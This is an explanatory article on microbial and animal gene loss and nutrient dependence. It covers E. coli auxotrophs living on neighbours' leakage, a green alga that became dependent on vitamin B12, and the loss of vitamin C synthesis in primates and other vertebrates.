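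The experiment shows that auxotrophs readily evolve when a researcher refills the medium with amino acids every day. The Black Queen hypothesis also requires other organisms to supply what the auxotrophs lack, but here most of the amino acids came from the researcher. To find out whether neighbours can supply them instead, Ramesh and colleagues watched single auxotrophic cells among cells that could make everything they needed.

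### Living on leakage from neighbours

The team used three engineered *E. coli* strains, each unable to make one amino acid (methionine, proline or tryptophan). They grew each strain in chambers with the wild type, at about one engineered cell to nine wild-type cells. The chambers were 0.04 mm long and wide but less than 0.001 mm deep, so the cells lay side by side. Fresh medium flowed past continuously. A microscope took pictures every five minutes for about 12 hours, and software measured how fast each cell grew.

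Without added amino acids, the wild type grew at 0.70 per hour and the auxotrophs at 0.23, which means the wild type doubled in about one hour and the auxotrophs in about three. The results were similar for all three amino acids and in all five repeats. When the researchers added the missing amino acid at 150 micromolar, the auxotrophs grew at 0.90 per hour and the wild type at 0.84. The auxotrophs' advantage with the added amino acid was much smaller than their disadvantage without it, and for methionine the advantage was only borderline statistically significant.

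The wild type also gained from the added amino acid, rising from 0.70 to 0.84. The auxotrophs exceeded the unsupplied wild type by 0.20, so the wild type got about 70 per cent of that gain without losing a gene. It may have gained partly by using the amino acid as food, but the result fits Chuang and colleagues' finding that a cell can turn a gene down and save most of what it would save by losing the gene.

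### Why leakage would have to be 25 times higher

Ramesh and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate how much leakage would make the loss worthwhile. The auxotrophs needed to grow about three times as fast to match the wild type, but the model put the necessary increase in leakage at about 25 times. A simplified version of the calculation shows why. The growth rate of an auxotroph is

μ = μₘₐₓ × x / (1 + x)

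where μₘₐₓ is its growth rate with a plentiful supply. The quantity x is the concentration of the amino acid inside the cell, divided by the concentration that allows growth at half speed. Growth rises steeply at first as x increases and then levels off.

With μₘₐₓ at 0.90, a growth rate of 0.23 corresponds to an x of about 0.34. To grow at 0.70 like the wild type, the cell needs an x of 3.5, about ten times higher. It also has to fill new cell volume three times as fast, so the amino acid must enter about 30 times as fast. The team's figure is a little lower, partly because they started from the faster-than-average growth of auxotrophs surrounded entirely by wild-type cells.

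The formulas in the 2012 Black Queen paper assume that growth rises in proportion to supply, in which case three times as much leakage would have been enough. The shape of the growth curve can therefore matter far more than the size of the saving.

The figure of 25 is a rough estimate because the team inferred leakage from growth rates instead of measuring it chemically. They also assumed that auxotrophs and wild-type cells take up and leak amino acids at the same rates. An auxotroph that evolved better uptake would need less leakage. A supplier can also evolve to release more if it gets something in return. *Strengthen or Weaken* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes *Salmonella* that evolved to release about 15 times as much methionine while living with an *E. coli* strain that needed it and supplied food in exchange. The supplier was a different species, so this doesn't show how much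 more *E. coli* could evolve to release.

### When auxotrophs have auxotrophs as neighbours

An auxotroph's daughters stay close to it at first, and they use the same amino acids without making any. Ramesh and colleagues compared each auxotroph's growth with the share of auxotrophs among the cells within 5 thousandths of a millimetre of it. When that share was 10 per cent higher, growth was 7 per cent slower for the methionine strain, 12 per cent for the proline strain and 9 per cent for the tryptophan strain. Individual cells varied widely, and the correlations were fairly weak, at −0.22 to −0.30.

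Wild-type cells also grew slightly more slowly with many auxotrophs around them. They can normally take back some of the amino acids they leak, and the auxotrophs may have prevented this. When the medium contained enough of the amino acid, neighbours no longer affected the growth of either strain.

This was a form of frequency dependence, but it could not produce a stable mixture because the auxotrophs were at a disadvantage even when rare. Clustering made the disadvantage worse as each mutant multiplied. Schakel and colleagues found that spatial separation instead helped a dependent mutant in their nitrogen-fixing bacteria, because the mutant could use up the glucose around it before its ancestor arrived. In Ramesh and colleagues' chambers, flowing medium kept replacing the glucose, so the auxotrophs probably couldn't hold an area this way.

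The experiment may have underestimated the effect of clustering, because growing cells pushed their neighbours out of the centre of the chambers and clusters could last only along the side walls. It was also short, involved one species under steady conditions, and left out starvation and cell death, both of which can release amino acids.

This may explain why D'Souza and Kost found auxotrophs even in populations without added amino acids. Their cells used up the medium every day, so some may have released amino acids as growth slowed or they died. D'Souza and Kost also suggest that auxotrophs could draw amino acids directly from other cells through thin tubes called nanotubes. In the later experiment, auxotrophs grew slowly even beside their suppliers, so contact alone was evidently not enough for fast growth. The two studies also used different strains and sugars, and nobody has compared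 the two sets of conditions directly.

### How common auxotrophs are in nature

If leakage from neighbours is usually so low, auxotrophs should be rare wherever bacteria have no other source of amino acids. But for years, genome surveys suggested that they were common nearly everywhere. D'Souza and colleagues (2014) examined 949 genomes and classed 76 per cent of the bacteria as auxotrophs. *Cell Growth Model with Stochastic Gene Expression Helps Understand the Growth Advantage* likewise describes most microbes as unable to make at least a few essential compounds.

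Ramoneda, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomic and environmental distribution of bacterial amino acid auxotrophies*, got a very different result when they examined 26,277 genomes. They estimated that 78.4 per cent of the bacteria could make all the amino acids in the analysis. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the 2014 count seems to have included other essential compounds. But Ramoneda and colleagues also argue that earlier surveys underestimated what bacteria can make, because a bacterium may make an amino acid with enzymes that nobody has identified yet. In one study they cite, bacteria from ten genera grew without added amino acids, although they were predicted from their genomes to need them. The researchers then found genes for 9 of the 11 apparently missing steps.

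To avoid this error, Ramoneda and colleagues classed a bacterium as an auxotroph only if at least 40 per cent of the genes in a pathway were missing. When they tested this rule on 171 bacteria known to make all their amino acids, they got false positives in only 0.4 per cent of cases. On 19 known auxotrophs, they missed 20 per cent of the amino acids that the bacteria could not make, but still correctly classed about 95 per cent of the bacteria as needing at least one.

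D'Souza and Kost think genome surveys undercount auxotrophs. Only one of the eight evolved auxotrophs they sequenced had lost genes directly involved in making an amino acid. The others mostly had changes elsewhere, including in genes that regulate the pathways, so a survey that looks for missing pathway genes would class them as self-sufficient. Both kinds of error can occur, but undercounting probably matters most for recent auxotrophs. Once a pathway stops working, its genes are likely to decay, which makes an older dependence easier to detect.

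The share of bacteria that could make every amino acid varied widely between habitats. It was 96.4 per cent in soil, 95.9 per cent in freshwater lakes and 91.5 per cent in surface seawater, but 81.8 per cent in cheese, 75.2 per cent in sourdough and 69.7 per cent on human skin. It was lowest in the human gut, at 41.6 per cent, and the mouth, at 24.7 per cent. The gut and mouth still had the most auxotrophs when the researchers compared only bacteria from one large group, the Proteobacteria, so differences in which groups live where don't explain the whole pattern.

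Auxotrophs are therefore most common where food or a host provides plenty of amino acids. Selection for saving resources could explain this, but so could decay from disuse. Ramoneda and colleagues found no significant link between the energy needed to make an amino acid and how often bacteria had lost the ability to make it. This seems to be evidence against selection, though it's hard to know how strong. Cells make less of the amino acids that need more energy, and may control those pathways more tightly, so losing any one pathway could save a similar amount of energy overall. Ramesh and colleagues offer this explanation for the nearly equal growth of their three auxotrophs.

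### Burst cells, hosts and other sources

Bacteria can get amino acids from dead cells as well as from living neighbours that leak them. Some bacteria kill others on contact, and viruses burst the cells they infect, releasing the amino acids inside. Ramesh and colleagues cite an estimate that viruses kill 20 to 40 per cent of marine bacteria every day. Living cells can also push out amino acids when stress or a nutrient shortage upsets their metabolism.

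*A mutant fitness assay identifies bacterial interactions* compared mutants of a marine bacterium growing with only their own species and with one or two others. Among the mutants with broken genes for making essential compounds, 24 changed significantly in fitness, and all 24 did better with other species present, by 2.8-fold on average. Fourteen of the broken genes were for making amino acids. The other species may have released the missing compounds while alive, but their numbers fell during the experiment, so stressed or dying cells may have been the source.

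Some free-living auxotrophs get their amino acids from unusual sources. *Udaeobacter*, a common soil bacterium that can't make several amino acids, probably feeds on the remains of dead bacteria. Members of the Bdellovibrionaceae can get amino acids from the bacteria they eat. *Pelagibacter* needs glycine but can make it from a compound that algae release. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that decaying organic matter allows auxotrophs to thrive in soil and water generally, but Ramoneda and colleagues found few auxotrophs in either. The supply of amino acids there may be too patchy or irregular for most bacteria to depend on.

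In the gut, the host and its food provide amino acids more steadily. Because this supply doesn't come from the auxotrophs' self-sufficient relatives, auxotrophs can keep spreading even after they have replaced most of those relatives. If the supply later falls, few bacteria of the same species may be left that can make the missing amino acids.

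## Vitamin B12 dependence evolved in a green alga

Many algae need vitamin B12 and, like the auxotrophs in the gut, get it from other species. Only some bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria) are known to make it, using about 20 enzymes. Algae become dependent on B12 by losing an enzyme that lets them live without it, whereas the ancestors of humans became dependent on vitamin C by losing the ability to make it. Researchers have seen a mutant with this enzyme loss arise and take over a laboratory population of a green alga that had not needed B12.

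### METE and METH

Some algae can make the amino acid methionine with either of two enzymes, METH, which needs vitamin B12, or METE, which does not. When B12 is available, these algae rely on METH and reduce the activity of their METE gene. When B12 runs out, they rely on METE. An alga with only METH needs a continuing supply of the vitamin.

METE is much less efficient than METH. Helliwell, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *Fundamental shift in vitamin B12 eco-physiology of a model alga*, cite measurements in which METH was 100 times as efficient a catalyst, and an estimate that one alga would need about 30 times more nitrogen and 42 times more zinc to make its methionine with METE. This difference explains why an alga uses B12 when it can get it, but not why it would lose METE, since an alga with both enzymes can already use METH.

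*Presence of vitamin B12 metabolism in the last common ancestor* (Dorrell, Nef and colleagues, 2024) searched genetic data from more than 1,600 plants and algae for both enzymes. The simplest explanation for the results is that a distant ancestor had both and its descendants lost one or the other. Algae that depend on B12 lost METE, while most land plants lost METH and so neither need nor use B12. Fifteen of the algae also had METE without METH, and most of these came from fresh water or land, or lived in partnership with other organisms. B12 may be scarce in those places, which would make METH less useful than METE.

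About half of the algae tested require B12 (171 of 326 species in one survey). Sayer, Llavero-Pasquina and colleagues (2023), in *Conserved cobalamin acquisition protein 1 is essential for vitamin B12 uptake*, report that 30 per cent of green algae and 96 per cent of species that take part in harmful blooms need it. Close relatives often differ. *Chlamydomonas nivalis* needs B12, but *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, which has both enzymes, does not. Algae have therefore probably lost METE many times, and several dependent species still carry remains of the gene, as Kazamia, Helliwell and colleagues (2016) note in *How mutualisms arise in phytoplankton communities*. The pattern may extend beyond algae. *Baltic Sea microbial cohorts exhibit catabolic specialization and anabolic interdependencies* (2026) reports that microbes with few of the genes for making B12 mostly have the gene for METH but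 not METE.

As with amino acids, a missing gene doesn't always make an organism dependent. Genetic surveys had classed the Antarctic alga *Phaeocystis antarctica* as needing B12 because it lacked the usual METE gene. Rao, Füssy and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible B12 ecophysiology of Phaeocystis antarctica*, used antibiotics to remove the bacteria from a culture and found that the alga still grew without B12. It has an unusual form of METE, fused to another protein, which the earlier surveys had missed.

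### One mutant in 46 populations

Helliwell and colleagues started 46 populations of *C. reinhardtii* from a single colony. Half grew with 1,000 nanograms of B12 per litre (ng/L), which is more than dependent algae need, and half grew without it. Three times a week, the team moved about 8,000 cells from each population into fresh medium, where they multiplied for roughly ten generations. Every ten transfers, the team checked whether the cells could still grow without B12.

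At transfer 60, one of the 23 populations supplied with vitamin B12 grew poorly without it. On plates lacking B12, some of its cells formed normal colonies and others formed tiny ones. The team tested samples stored earlier and later in the experiment and found that the cells that formed tiny colonies had risen from 1.6 per cent of the population at transfer 40 to 99.7 per cent by transfer 70. None of the other populations contained these cells.

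The cause was a transposon, a stretch of DNA that can move within the genome. It was 238 base pairs (DNA "letters") long and had landed in the METE gene, where it introduced a signal that stops the cell from finishing the protein. The team found no METE protein in a clone of these cells.

Between transfers 40 and 70, the ratio of dependent to independent cells rose about 20,000-fold. Over some 300 generations, that requires an average growth advantage of nearly 5 per cent, which is far too large to explain by drift in a population that never fell much below 8,000 cells. But it doesn't prove that losing METE was useful, because the transposon might have landed in a cell that already had another helpful mutation, and the broken gene would then have spread with it.

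Helliwell and colleagues first tested whether the rise in dependent cells would happen again. They took the sample from transfer 50, when fewer than 30 per cent of the cells were dependent, and grew it for ten more transfers at several B12 concentrations. Dependent cells increased again at 200 ng/L and above. This makes it very unlikely that the first rise was an accident, but the dependent cells were descendants of the same mutant, so any other helpful mutation would have been present again.

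A comparison of growth rates gives better evidence about METE itself. With plenty of B12, ten dependent clones had a maximum growth rate about 9 per cent higher than ten independent clones from the same population, though the difference was not statistically significant. The dependent clones did grow significantly faster than ten revertants, which were descendants of dependent cells in which the transposon had since left the METE gene. Revertants should carry nearly all the other mutations that the dependent cells carry, so their slower growth suggests that the broken gene caused the advantage. The revertants averaged 0.144 per hour, close to the independent clones' 0.146. The team didn't sequence whole genomes, so other mutations may have contributed.

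It is still unclear what the mutant saved. *C. reinhardtii* turns METE down when B12 is available, so a cell that keeps the gene makes very little of the enzyme. In Chuang and colleagues' experiment, deleting a gene that *E. coli* had already turned down brought no advantage. Helliwell and colleagues suggest that even a little METE may be a burden in some unidentified way. The mutant meets the Black Queen condition in that it grew faster after losing the function, but nobody has shown that it did so by saving a scarce resource.

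The experiment also provides little evidence about how often such mutants arise. One appeared in 1 of 23 populations with B12 and in none of 23 without it, which is hardly a difference. The evidence that the vitamin made the loss possible is that the mutant then spread with B12 and could barely grow without it.

### How the loss can become permanent

The first dependent cells could still recover. When Helliwell and colleagues put them on plates without B12, the cells formed tiny colonies within eight days. Three days later, darker patches of healthy cells appeared inside some colonies. In these cells, the transposon had cut itself out completely, leaving a working METE gene.

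The team also examined 11 colonies that showed no sign of recovery after 15 days. Ten still had the transposon. In the other, clone 7, the transposon had gone but had left nine base pairs behind. Cells read genes three bases at a time, so the extra bases didn't disrupt the rest of the gene, but they added three amino acids to a part of the enzyme that hardly varies between species. The enzyme no longer worked, and clone 7 stayed dependent on B12.

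A cell with the transposon can recover through a single clean excision, which happened often enough for revertants to appear on an ordinary plate. Clone 7 would need a mutation that removed or made up for those nine letters, which is much less likely. While B12 is plentiful, clone 7 should grow about as well as the cells that can still recover, because none of them makes METE. Selection then doesn't preserve the ability to recover, and the useless gene can decay further, as it evidently has in the dependent species that carry only its remains.

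Whether an alga can regain its independence may therefore depend on how long the B12 supply lasts. If B12 disappears soon after the alga loses METE, revertants can take over. Helliwell and colleagues call this a "get out of jail free card" and suggest that it could help to explain why closely related algae differ in their need for B12. If B12 disappears only after the gene has decayed, the population will probably die out unless it finds another source. An alga can revert this way only if a transposon caused the loss. One that lost METE through a large deletion could not revert, even soon afterwards.

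### Relying on bacteria for B12

Sayer and colleagues report that cells lacking METE die within a few days without B12. In *Exploring the onset of B12-based mutualisms using a recently evolved Chlamydomonas auxotroph*, Bunbury, Deery and colleagues (2022) summarise their group's 2020 finding that clone 7 cells deprived of the vitamin grew larger, accumulated starch and fat, and died in greater numbers. The alga apparently keeps storing energy for a time after it can no longer multiply normally.

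In nature the B12 would have to come from bacteria. Helliwell and colleagues first tried growing the original dependent cells with three species of soil bacteria that make it. After five days the algae were growing well in every flask, even those with neither bacteria nor B12, because revertants had multiplied. The team repeated the test with clone 7, which could not revert. All three species kept it alive, though at a lower density than with added B12, and it did not grow without a source of the vitamin.

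Bunbury and colleagues then grew clone 7, its B12-independent ancestor and a B12-independent revertant each with *Mesorhizobium loti*, one of the three bacteria, for 20 days. They added no B12 and no food for the bacteria, which had to live on what the algae released. Clone 7 grew more slowly than the other two strains and reached a lower density. The loss that had been an advantage in the 2015 experiment was a handicap when bacteria were the only source of B12. Ramesh and colleagues' *E. coli* auxotrophs also did badly on what their neighbours leaked.

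The bacteria could make enough B12 when they had enough food. *M. loti* growing alone on glycerol released almost 1,000 ng/L in six days, about the concentration in the 2015 experiment. When the team added glycerol to flasks containing both species, the bacteria became about ten times as numerous, and so did clone 7 a day or two later. Adding B12 also increased clone 7 about tenfold but had no clear effect on the bacteria, so the extra algae evidently didn't provide them with more food.

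The bacteria also didn't make more B12 because the alga needed it. Flasks with both species contained 45 per cent less B12 than flasks with the same density of bacteria alone. Removing the vitamin from the water, either by changing the medium or by letting starved algae absorb it, didn't make the bacteria produce more.

Bacteria that released more B12 greatly helped the alga, but they declined when mixed with bacteria that released less. Bunbury and colleagues used *E. coli* that they had engineered to make B12, and a mutant of the same strain that lacked a protein for taking B12 back up. The mutant left about 50 per cent more B12 in the medium. After three days, clone 7 was more than 100 times as dense with the mutant as with the other strain, and the mutant was 1.6 times as dense as the other strain. But when both strains shared a flask with the alga, the mutant's share of the bacteria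 fell over nine days and the alga almost disappeared. The mutant grew more slowly, either because it lacked the protein or because of the antibiotic-resistance gene inserted in its place. The extra food from the algae was also equally available to both strains because the flask was well mixed. The researchers suggest that bacteria that release more B12 could succeed if they lived attached to the algae they supplied and so received more of the food.

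Natural waters contain far less B12 than the 2015 experiment provided. Sayer and colleagues report an average of 6.2 picomolar in most of the sea and up to 87 picomolar in some coastal waters, while laboratory cultures of dependent algae need at least 10 to 50. The experiment used 1,000 ng/L, or about 740 picomolar, and the replay used 200 ng/L, or about 150 picomolar, which is still well above the coastal maximum. Algae may get more B12 than the seawater averages suggest, because organisms take it up quickly and concentrations can be much higher close to the bacteria that release it. But the experiment shows only that dependence can evolve when B12 is abundant, and how often wild algae live in such conditions for hundreds of generations is uncertain.

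### From foraging to farming

Kazamia and colleagues proposed the Foraging-to-Farming hypothesis to explain how algae come to depend on bacteria. In their account, an alga starts with both enzymes and, like a forager, uses B12 whenever some is available. If it lives beside B12-producing bacteria for long enough, its METE gene stays turned down and may be lost. The alga then has to keep the bacteria nearby. When B12 becomes scarce, selection favours algae that "farm" the bacteria by releasing food for them.

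The researchers present their farming account as an alternative to the Black Queen hypothesis, though it can also complement it. In their reading, Black Queen losses happen because nutrients are scarce and selection favours small genomes, and these losses burden the helpers. In the farming account, the loss happens because B12 is plentiful, and the suppliers benefit because the alga feeds them. Selection could then favour releasing B12, so the function need not be leaky in the usual sense.

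The Black Queen and farming accounts differ less than they seem to. The Black Queen condition, B > C, doesn't require a small genome or a generally poor environment, and Morris and colleagues allowed for helpers that benefit from their beneficiaries. The main difference is that the farming account predicts that, after the gene loss, the beneficiary will evolve to support its supplier.

The alga also differs from the cases in which a mutant relies on its own relatives, because a cell with METE supplies nothing to a cell without it. Dependent cells therefore don't reduce their own supply as they replace independent ones. This probably explains why the dependent cells reached 99.7 per cent, while the amino-acid auxotrophs in D'Souza and Kost's experiment never exceeded 20 per cent.

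The experiments support the first half of the farming account better than the second. A steady supply of B12 allowed an alga to lose METE, although the mutant spread because it grew faster and not simply because the unused gene decayed. Clone 7 showed little sign of farming. *M. loti* grew better with it than alone, but the independent strains fed the bacteria about equally well. *Lobomonas rostrata*, an alga that has long depended on B12, seems to have a closer relationship with the same bacterium. The two settle at a steady ratio of about 30 bacteria to each algal cell, and earlier studies found that *M. loti* made more B12 when grown with this alga. That could be the result of farming or simply a difference between the two species of alga. Bunbury and colleagues followed clone 7 for weeks rather than hundreds of generations, so their results don't rule out that it would evolve to support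 its suppliers if it lived with them for longer.

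## Vitamin C loss and scurvy

Humans, like the alga's clone 7, need a vitamin because of one broken gene. Most vertebrates make their own vitamin C from the sugar glucose. Humans, monkeys, guinea pigs and several other groups have lost the enzyme for the last step, and they develop scurvy if their food contains too little vitamin C. This is probably the best-known case of an animal becoming dependent by losing a gene, but it is a poor example of the Black Queen hypothesis, because the vitamin comes from food rather than from neighbours that leak it, and nobody has shown that losing the gene saved a useful amount of any resource.

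### The last step and its gene

The body uses vitamin C, or ascorbate, to make collagen, the protein that strengthens skin, gums and blood vessels. The vitamin also neutralises reactive forms of oxygen. Animals make it in several steps, and Grădinaru and Popa (2025), in *Vitamin C*, give the last one as

L-gulono-1,4-lactone + O₂ → ascorbate + H₂O₂

The enzyme L-gulonolactone oxidase carries out this step. Its gene is GULO, which some researchers write as GLO. The reaction also produces hydrogen peroxide, the same poison that *Prochlorococcus* relies on other microbes to remove.

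In every vertebrate examined, the inability to make vitamin C comes from the loss of one gene, GULO. Drouin, Godin and Pagé (2011) explain in *The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates* that disabling GULO affects only vitamin C, whereas disabling an earlier gene in the pathway would affect other molecules too. The enzyme just before GULO, regucalcin, also helps cells control their calcium and respond to oxidative damage, according to Duque, Vieira and colleagues (2022) in *The evolution of vitamin C biosynthesis and transport in animals*. Mice without regucalcin survive, but their cells age faster and they die younger. A diet rich in vitamin C may therefore be enough to keep a mutant without GULO healthy, but it does not prevent the other harms of losing regucalcin.

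Fish provide further evidence that the gene for regucalcin has another use. Teleosts, the group that includes most living fish, lost GULO about 200 million years ago, yet zebrafish and salmon still have the regucalcin gene. It would probably have decayed long ago if it had been useful only for making vitamin C.

### Which animals lost the gene

Lampreys, sharks, lungfish and sturgeons all make vitamin C, so early vertebrates almost certainly did too. The known vertebrate losses are:

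| Group | Estimated time of loss | Condition of GULO today |
|---|---|---|
| Teleost fishes | 200 to 210 million years ago | No trace found |
| Haplorhine primates (tarsiers, monkeys, apes and humans) | About 61 million years ago | About half of its 12 coding segments missing |
| Guinea pigs | About 14 million years ago | Badly damaged, with pieces missing |
| Some bats | Within the last 3 million years in one genus | Often complete, or with a few small faults |
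| Some songbirds | Unknown | Gene data incomplete |

Researchers estimate when fish lost the ability to make vitamin C from the fish family tree. No teleost that researchers have reliably tested makes vitamin C, but sturgeons and bowfins, whose ancestors branched off earlier, still do. The loss therefore probably happened after those branches separated and before the living teleosts diverged from one another.

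Researchers estimated when primates and guinea pigs lost the gene by comparing broken copies with working ones. Once a gene is broken, mutations that change its protein survive as often as harmless ones. Suppose a lineage separated from its relatives 70 million years ago, and a working gene keeps 20 per cent of the protein-changing mutations that arise, while a broken one keeps 100 per cent. If the lineage's broken gene has kept 60 per cent over the whole period, which is midway between the two rates, it must have been broken for half that time, or 35 million years.

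The estimate of 61 million years for primates fits their family tree. Lemurs and lorises still have a working gene, and Mansueto and Good (2024), in *Conservation of a Chromosome 8 Inversion and Exon Mutations Confirm Common Gulonolactone*, estimate that their branch split from the haplorhines about 70 million years ago. They also suspect that the pika, a small relative of the rabbit, has lost the gene, though they inferred this only from its DNA.

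The first B12-dependent algae could grow without B12 again when a piece of DNA jumped back out of the broken gene. Primates can't regain the ability to make vitamin C as easily, because so much of their GULO gene is missing.

### Whether bats and birds regained it

In 1976, researchers found no sign of the enzyme in the livers of 34 bat species from six families and concluded that no bat could make vitamin C. In 2011, another team found working GULO genes in two species missing from that survey, a fruit bat (*Rousettus leschenaultii*) and a roundleaf bat (*Hipposideros armiger*). The genes were four to six times less active than in mice. Because both bats have close relatives that can't make the vitamin, Drouin and colleagues took the finding as conclusive evidence that evolution can reactivate an inactivated gene.

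It now seems more likely that these two bats never lost the gene. In *Recent Loss of Vitamin C Biosynthesis Ability in Bats*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sequenced half of its coding segments in 16 species and found 11 intact versions and 5 broken ones. They also reconstructed the protein in extinct ancestors. In the common ancestor of these bats, about 58 million years ago, the protein had only two changes from the version in related mammals. It had seven in the ancestor of the fruit-bat family, about 23 million years ago, and 13 in the ancestor of the flying foxes (*Pteropus*), about 3 million years ago. A gene that had been useless since the first bats should have gathered far more damage. Cui and colleagues conclude that the ancestral bat could make vitamin C and that some of its descendants lost the ability recently.

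In flying foxes, protein-changing mutations have survived at about 65 per cent of the rate of silent ones, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 100 per cent expected of a useless gene. One flying fox, *Pteropus vampyrus*, has a GULO gene with no obvious break, but its protein differs at eight positions that are identical in 11 other mammals, so it probably doesn't work. An intact sequence therefore doesn't prove that a bat makes vitamin C. The 16 species studied came from Africa, Asia and Australia, whereas most of the bats known to lack the enzyme live in the Americas, so these results don't show when the American bats lost it.

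The argument that some songbirds regained the ability to make vitamin C is based on their family tree, in which species that can't make it are scattered among species that can. Drouin and colleagues count two clear regains, one in the lineage of crows and treepies and one in a genus of babblers. If the first songbirds couldn't make the vitamin, the pattern requires four regains. If they could, the history with the fewest changes has three regains and two losses.

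However, this method treats regaining a gene as no less likely than losing it. There are many ways to break a gene and very few to restore it, so a history with more changes, all of them losses, may be more probable. Gene sequences could help settle the question, but the data for birds are poor. Duque and colleagues found neither GULO nor the gene for absorbing vitamin C from the gut in 13 of 67 bird species. Birds with neither gene would have no known way to get the vitamin, and the researchers suspect that the genome data are incomplete.

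There is better evidence that some invertebrates regained the ability to make vitamin C by a different route. *Multiple independent L-gulonolactone oxidase (GULO) gene losses and vitamin C synthesis reacquisition* (Henriques, Duque and colleagues, 2019) describes repeated losses of the gene among invertebrates. Insects and nematode worms have no GULO, yet fruit flies, silkworms and one well-studied nematode make vitamin C. Silkworms appear to use an enzyme from a distantly related family for the last step of synthesis, though at some stages the larvae make too little and need more from their food.

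### Rich diets and the neutral account

Drouin and colleagues argue that losing GULO was neutral, meaning it neither helped nor harmed the animals. All the vertebrates known to lack the gene eat food with plenty of vitamin C. The recommended intake for an American adult is about 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day. Wild gorillas eat 20 to 30 milligrams per kilogram, howler monkeys 88, spider monkeys 106 and one species of bat 258.

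The comparison with humans probably makes these surpluses look larger than they are. Grădinaru and Popa report that macaques and squirrel monkeys need 23 to 35 milligrams of vitamin C per kilogram of body weight a day. If howler and spider monkeys have similar needs, they eat 2.5 to 5 times as much as they need. A gorilla with the same needs would have little or nothing to spare.

The losses also aren't tied to one type of diet. *Vitamin C Levels in Different Organs of Bat Species from Different Food Groups* points out that bats that can't make vitamin C include species that eat fruit, nectar, insects and blood. Among both bats and songbirds, closely related species with similar diets can differ in whether they make the vitamin. But Drouin and colleagues know of no species that lacks the enzyme and lives only on food poor in vitamin C, such as seeds.

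This is good evidence that the loss did little harm, meaning that the cost of loss, C, in the Black Queen formulas was close to zero. It is much weaker evidence about the benefit, B, because a mutant with a small advantage would also have needed a diet rich in vitamin C to survive. Both the neutral and adaptive accounts therefore predict that animals without GULO will eat plenty of vitamin C.

Chance could have produced the losses in the time available. According to the standard theory, neutral mutations take over a population at the same rate as they arise in a single copy of the gene, whatever the population's size. If mutation disables one in a million copies of GULO each generation, the mutation that eventually takes over would arise after about a million generations on average. For an animal with a five-year generation, that is 5 million years, a short time compared with the history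 of primates. The diet would have to stay rich in vitamin C throughout, or selection would start to remove the mutants.

### Possible advantages of the loss

Each molecule of vitamin C that an animal makes produces a molecule of peroxide, and the process also uses up glutathione, which cells need to protect themselves against oxidative damage. *Evolution of alternative biosynthetic pathways for vitamin C following plastid acquisition* suggests that natural selection may have favoured the loss of GULO in some animals for this reason. An animal that gets its vitamin C from food still has the vitamin's protection but doesn't produce the peroxide that comes from making it.

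Drouin and colleagues reject this explanation because selection should then have acted against bats and birds regaining GULO. That objection is much weaker if bats never lost the gene. Still, the harm may be small, because most mammals make vitamin C all their lives and also have catalase and other enzymes that remove peroxide. The best test would be to give animals with and without GULO the same ample diet and measure whether peroxide from the enzyme harms those that have it.

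Grădinaru and Popa also discuss the idea that uric acid took over some of vitamin C's protective function in primates. This would have made losing the gene less harmful, but it wouldn't explain why the loss was an advantage.

The remains of the gene have not settled whether selection favoured its loss. Mansueto and Good found 59 changes that all the haplorhines in their study shared, and far fewer on later branches of the family tree, such as 11 in the great apes and humans. They suggest that selection may have relaxed early on, or may even have strongly favoured changes in the gene. However, one disabling mutation is enough to stop an animal making the enzyme. Dozens more would bring no further benefit, so the large number of early changes is weak evidence that selection favoured the loss.

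### Worms that need their host's vitamin C

A mouse experiment provides the strongest evidence so far that lacking vitamin C can be an advantage. *Loss of vitamin C biosynthesis protects from the pathology of a parasitic infection* (2025) tested whether the deficiency protects against schistosomes, parasitic flatworms that infect about 250 million people. The larvae live in fresh water and enter through the skin, and the adults live in blood vessels. Most of the damage comes from the body's reaction to the worms' eggs.

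Earlier experiments had already suggested that the worms need vitamin C. In 1944, researchers infected guinea pigs on a diet without it, and the worms produced malformed eggs. *Systematically improved in vitro culture conditions reveal new insights into the reproductive biology of the human parasite* reports that worm pairs kept outside a host in a standard medium began to lay abnormal eggs after about six days, but pairs in a medium with added vitamin C, red blood cells and cholesterol kept laying normally.

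In the 2025 study, Michalis Agathocleous of UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, and his colleagues infected normal mice and mice without the gene (written *Gulo* in mice). They fed the second group a diet low in vitamin C. Most of the normal mice died, compared with 5 per cent of the mice without *Gulo*, according to UT Southwestern's *Loss of vitamin C synthesis protects animals from schistosomiasis* (2025). The normal mice developed swollen livers and spleens and clusters of immune cells around the eggs. The mice without *Gulo* had much less of this damage and passed few or no eggs in their faeces.

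The worms grew normally in the deprived mice, but the females could not make proper eggs. Their cells need vitamin C to remove certain chemical marks from histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around. When the marks remained, the cells that supply the egg with yolk and shell material did not develop.

Mice that went without vitamin C continuously also got scurvy, so the team gave some mice the vitamin intermittently. The Star's *Why humans can’t make vitamin C in our bodies* (2026) describes mice that received it before infection and for the first few weeks afterwards. Their livers did not swell, their spleens grew far less than those of normal mice, and they avoided scurvy. According to Agathocleous, the worms lay eggs every day, whereas scurvy takes months to develop, so a temporary shortage harms the parasite first.

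The experiment shows convincingly that a shortage of vitamin C can save an infected mouse, but it is much weaker evidence about why primates lost GULO, because the protection came from the shortage and not from the missing gene. A mutant that ate as much vitamin C as a howler monkey would probably have had enough in its blood to supply the worms too. For the loss to have spread in this way, early primates must have had shortages severe enough to stop the worms but too brief to cause scurvy. Seasonal fruit might have produced such shortages. These primates must also have met a similar parasite often enough for the protection to outweigh the harm.

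Other animals would have shared part of the benefit, because a host that passes no eggs makes its surroundings safer for every potential host, including those with a working GULO gene. The mutant would have gained an advantage over them only through the improvement in its own survival or reproduction.

Results for other infections are mixed. Rajan, Paciorkowski and colleagues (2003), in *Ascorbic Acid Is a Requirement for the Morphogenesis of the Human Filarial Parasite*, found that the larvae of another parasitic worm need outside vitamin C to complete one of their moults. But malaria parasites multiplied about as fast in mice without *Gulo* as in normal mice, and killed about as many. Skerniskyte, Mulet and colleagues report in *Ascorbate deficiency increases progression of shigellosis in guinea pigs and mice infection models* that a shortage made shigellosis, a bacterial gut infection,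 worse in both animals. Agathocleous had also found in 2017 that a shortage promotes leukaemia. The net effect of low vitamin C therefore depends on which diseases an animal meets.

The headline of Refractor's *Humans stopped producing our own Vitamin C to fight parasitic infections* presents the parasite explanation as established. But Agathocleous says the loss may still have been neutral, since there is no way to test formally for selection on this gene in ancient primates.

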